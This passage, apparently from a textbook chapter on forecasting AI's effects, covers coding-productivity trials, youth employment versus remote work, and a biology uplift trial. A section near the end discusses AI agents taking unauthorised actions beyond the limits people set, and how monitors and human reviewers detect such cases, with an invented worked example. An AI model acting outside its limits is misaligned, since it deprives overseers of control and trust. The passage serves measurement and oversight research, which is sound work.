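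A forecaster also has to predict how many people will use AI and for what. Suppose AI halves the time some tasks take, those tasks fill 30% of the working day, and 40% of workers use AI for them. Total working time falls by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6%. If the forecaster knows only that AI saves 40% to 60% of the time, the tasks fill 20% to 40% of the day, and 20% to 60% of workers will use it, the fall could be between 1.6% and 14.4%.

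Even heavy use of AI can have a small effect. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but that this raised programmers' output of code by only 3.6%.

### A randomised trial of AI coding tools

We can't observe what would have happened without AI, and the best substitute is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who uses it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran one for METR with 16 programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one.

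Everyone expected AI to save time, but it took more:

| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured change was +2% to +39%. The experts had a reason to forecast carefully, because Becker and colleagues offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast and the rest up to $100.

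The programmers were fairly good at forecasting how long each task would take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They could tell long tasks from short ones but were wrong about the difference AI made. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they got no direct feedback on that difference. This may be why they still believed after the trial that AI had saved them time.

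The trial is good evidence about these programmers and the AI tools of early 2025, but it covers a narrow reference class. The projects were large and about ten years old on average, and the programmers knew them well. Becker and colleagues found signs that the nature of the projects and the programmers' familiarity with them both contributed to the slowdown, and they said that AI might save a lot of time on small new projects.

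### How adoption spoiled the next trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder.

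Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and all tasks take equally long without it. The true saving is 25%. If programmers hold back 60% of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 14%. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

The original forecast of a 24% saving was clearly wrong for early 2025. But it lies within the interval for the returning programmers less than a year later, so it may have been roughly right about the later tools. A forecast of a tool's effect needs to state the date and preferably the tool's version.

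### Code written, software released and software used

Researchers who can't run a trial can compare people who have started using AI with similar people who haven't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year, measured by merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before they merge it into the main version.

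Ten months later, active programmers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. That 2.09-fold increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared each programmer's change with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods compared adopters only with programmers who hadn't yet adopted AI. They gave average increases of about 14% and 18% over the whole period after adoption, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

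The gain was also larger in newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects, although newer AI tools probably explain part of the difference between the two studies.

Counting pull requests leaves out the added work for reviewers. Each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

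In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked programming work through stages closer to the customer. They used records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active programmer from one year earlier, because so many people now use AI. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

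Suppose three people had forecast what AI would do to software output. One said it would double, another said it would rise by a quarter, and a third said it would not change. Each could claim to be right by choosing a suitable measure:

| Measure of output | Estimated level with AI (1 = without) | Closest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | Doubles |
| Sets of changes saved ("commits") | 2.8 | Doubles |
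| Pull requests | 2.5 | Doubles |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | Rises by a quarter |
| Versions released to users | 1.3 | Rises by a quarter |
| Use of new apps in their first three months | No increase found | No change |

The last row comes from total use in four app marketplaces, so it isn't an estimate per programmer like the others.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means not easily at all. For a single stage where code C and human work H matter equally and both start at 1, output would be

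Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If AI doubles the amount of code while human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and unlimited code would add hardly any more.

The limit would rise if AI could review code and prepare releases, so today's ratio of code to releases is a poor guide to the distant future. New apps may also take more than three months to attract users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are low quality or people haven't discovered them yet.

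### When people or AI models estimate the comparison

Some researchers estimate the missing comparison from opinions or a model. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Repeating the survey in March 2027 would be a weak test of that forecast, because the same people could misjudge the outcome in the same way. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

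Epoch AI uses three AI models to estimate how long each change to one of OpenAI's programs would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. This gives a consistent measure for thousands of changes, but errors that the models share won't cancel out.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He had to assume that a line of code was worth as much as before. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code rose far more than releases, which is a good reason to doubt that assumption. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

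### Young workers and the rival explanation

The most closely watched evidence on jobs concerns people aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that from November 2022 to June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed fifths. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and there is no comparable gap among older workers.

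Earlier versions of the paper reported headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm. Under the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025. It has since grown by four percentage points, not the six you would get by comparing the first headline figure with the latest.

AI also affects the less exposed group, so that group doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Suppose each group would have had 100 young workers without AI, and AI causes ten from the more exposed group to take jobs in the less exposed group instead. The gap would be 1 − 90/110, or 18%, even though total youth employment hadn't changed. Nobody knows how much of the real gap comes from such moves. They can't explain all of it, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2% while employment in every older age group grew.

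Remote work is a serious rival explanation. Managers may find it harder to train and supervise beginners who work from home, and the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI. The study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

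AI and remote work each seemed to explain the decline in junior hiring when examined separately. Occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one had a junior share of new hires about five percentage points lower by 2025. When both effects were estimated together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Such closely related causes are hard to separate. In the simplest statistical model, a correlation of r between two causes increases the data needed to estimate each one's effect by a factor of

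1/(1 − r²)

which is about 2.5 when r is 0.77. Hundreds of millions of hires help less than one might expect, since everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score. Lambert and Schindler also tested whether poor measurement of AI exposure could have hidden a real effect, and concluded that the errors would have to be implausibly large.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

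Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they allow for remote work, partly using data that Lambert and Schindler gave them. They also find that the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, which we wouldn't expect if remote work were the cause. But the gap shrinks when they allow for the education an occupation requires, and some differences between the occupations began before ChatGPT. They present their results as a description, not an estimate of what AI caused.

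The two teams also measured different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in work up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires up to 2025. AI might have had little effect on hiring in 2023 and a larger one in 2026. We have good evidence that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

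More data from the same occupations may not settle the dispute. It would help more to compare firms that adopted AI but kept staff in the office with firms that went remote without adopting AI. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed workplace data on AI adoption for such comparisons. Even then, firms that choose to adopt AI may differ from the others in ways that affect hiring.

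### What counts as adoption

Researchers can measure AI adoption by asking people whether they use it, but the result depends on whom they ask and what they count as use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of US workers used AI. A survey of firms can give a very different figure, because it may count a firm with one user the same as a firm with a thousand.

Changing a survey question's wording can also make its results hard to compare over time. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses about AI, and in November 2025 it broadened the question. Suppose 10% of firms use AI to make their products and another 7% use it only for office work. If a survey asks first about products and later about any use, reported adoption will rise from 10% to 17% even if no firm changes what it does.

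A forecast of 15% adoption would be too high for the narrow question and too low for the broad one, so forecasters should quote the exact question. A survey organisation can connect the old and new series by asking some firms both questions in the same month. Without that overlap, it is safer to measure growth only from the date the question changed.

Adoption is also a poor measure of AI's effects. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked surveys of AI use to official employment records. The study found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

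### A biology trial with too few successes

Some possible effects of AI are rare and very harmful, such as helping an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. Nobody can wait for enough disasters to measure the effect, so researchers test an earlier step.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time.

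The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

We can calculate how large a trial would have to be to detect a doubling. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

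n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. That chance is the trial's *power*. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.132,

n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.0044 ≈ 320

A trial would need about 640 people in all, more than four times as many as took part. About 250 people per group would be enough for the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which looks only for an improvement. They calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

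The trial was too small for its main test because the researchers overestimated the base rate and expected far more people to succeed. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference.

Other measures were more informative. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This evidence makes a modest benefit more likely than none, but it applies to the models of mid-2025, which companies had largely replaced by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

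### Forecasts of the trial and of the harm itself

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast the trial before they knew the result:

| Median forecast of success | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

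The trial was too small to measure AI's effect well, but it was large enough to show that some of these forecasts were wrong. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. A small trial can test a forecast of one group's success rate much better than a forecast of the difference between two groups.

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst. This is only weak evidence that general forecasting skill beats expertise, because it comes from one trial with small groups.

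After learning the results, the forecasters gave a median forecast of a 7% success rate for the AI group if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. Half of their forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. A repeat of the same size could not distinguish between forecasts this close, since a true rate of 7% would usually produce from 1 to 10 successes among 77 people.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The outbreak had to kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage to count. Among those who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. A year without such an outbreak would be almost equally likely under either forecast.

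The forecasters also said that if a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Policymakers can therefore see in advance how much weight the forecasters would give to a new trial, but this isn't evidence that the estimate is correct. Success in the laboratory is only one step towards an outbreak, and nobody has measured how often the other steps would follow.

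### Counting unauthorised actions by AI agents

In 2026 AI developers disclosed cases in which AI agents had acted outside the limits people had set for them. There is no long record of such events, so it is tempting to count the published cases and extend the trend. But the number of published cases depends on how closely people look and how much they disclose:

reported cases = actual cases × share detected × share disclosed

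An invented example shows how misleading the count can be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 1 million | 4 million |
| Actual cases | 100 | 200 |
| Share detected | 10% | 30% |
| Share of detected cases disclosed | 50% | 50% |
| Reported cases | 5 | 30 |
| Actual cases per million tasks | 100 | 50 |

Reported cases rise sixfold, actual cases double, and the rate per task halves. The number of actual cases matters most to possible victims, while the rate per task shows whether agents are becoming more reliable. Neither can be worked out from reported cases alone.

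Seismologists also miss earthquakes too small for their instruments, but they know roughly which sizes they miss. AI developers know less about what they miss, because an agent's unauthorised action may look like ordinary work. Developers may also leave a case unpublished because they think it is too minor or that publishing it would harm them.

If two independent searches cover the same records, their overlap gives a rough estimate of the total. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 20 cases, human reviewers find 15, and 6 cases are on both lists. The monitor caught 6 of the reviewers' 15 cases, or 40%. If it catches the same share of all cases, the total is about 20/0.4 = 50. Together, the searches found 29 different cases, so about 21 remain undiscovered. If both searches tend to find the same obvious cases, the true total is higher.

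Forecasters also need a rule for what counts as one case. An episode involving hundreds of copies of an agent could count as one event or hundreds. The copies share a model and often the same instructions, so they aren't independent. A forecaster might usefully predict how many separate episodes a named group of companies will disclose by a given date, under a fixed reporting rule.

### When forecasts influence decisions about AI

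Forecasts of AI's effects are often performative, meaning they influence the outcomes they predict, because people use them to decide what to build, buy, regulate or release. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, the technology chief announced that output would double, staff adopted AI in large numbers, and output doubled. Nobody knows how many would have adopted it without the announcement.

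Programmers could also have reached his target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, which would have distorted the measure. When he and his colleagues checked, they found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Output also changed little when the target was announced and rose only as each programmer began to use AI. These findings suggest that the increase in code was real, but they don't show that the extra code was useful.

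Expectations may affect jobs in the same way. Employers who believe that AI will soon do junior work may stop hiring beginners now. Employment would then fall as forecast even if AI proved bad at the work. Data on what AI does at these firms would help to show whether jobs fell because AI was doing the work or because employers expected it to. A later recovery in hiring at firms where AI had disappointed would also help.

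A warning can instead prevent the harm it predicts, as the hospital's infection forecasts did. For example, a forecast that a new AI model will help criminals might lead its developer to restrict access or a government to pass a law. In such cases, the forecaster should give one probability with the precautions and another without them.

Researchers can sometimes safely test what happens without precautions. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, in a laboratory where the researchers controlled the materials. Their results are therefore some evidence of what the models could do for a novice, whatever restrictions companies later put on the public versions.

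Investment is harder to separate from the forecast. If investors believe that AI will transform the economy, they pay for more computers and research, which may make AI better and encourage more firms to use it. A forecast of AI's economic effects should therefore state how much investment it assumes. Otherwise, a forecaster can blame any failed forecast on investors spending too little.

### A procedure for judging a claimed effect

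Take the claim that AI will cut employment of young programmers by 20% by the end of 2028. Before deciding how far to believe it, a reader can work through five steps:

1. Name the comparison. The claim could mean 20% below today's number, 20% below the number without AI, or 20% below what it would be if young programmers had kept pace with other young workers. The first and third can be calculated from employment records. For the second, the forecaster has to explain how anyone could estimate the missing number.

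2. Fix the measure. For example, it could be the number of full-time programmers aged 22 to 25 in a named set of payroll records. The forecaster should also say what will happen if the job titles or the sample change. A rise in code written or in AI use would not be evidence for this claim.

3. Choose the reference class. One option is the effect of earlier programming tools on junior jobs, and another is the record of past forecasts about AI's effects. In both of the trials described above, experts expected AI to help much more than it did, whereas most of the forecasts of AI capabilities that have come due were too low. Two trials are too few to calculate a correction, but they are a good reason not to treat a forecast of rapid progress in AI as a forecast of equally rapid effects.

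4. Find the date of the first informative outcome. If the decline were steady from the end of 2026, employment should be about 10% lower by the end of 2027. If the figure normally moves by 5% a year for other reasons, one year would give some evidence and two years would give more. For a rare harm, the reader should instead calculate how many events or participants a useful test would need.

5. Write down what would count against the claim. One such result would be a fall of less than 5% by the end of 2027. Another would be an equally large fall at similar firms that hardly use AI, which would suggest a different cause. The forecaster should agree to these tests before the data arrive and say how much each result would change the forecast.
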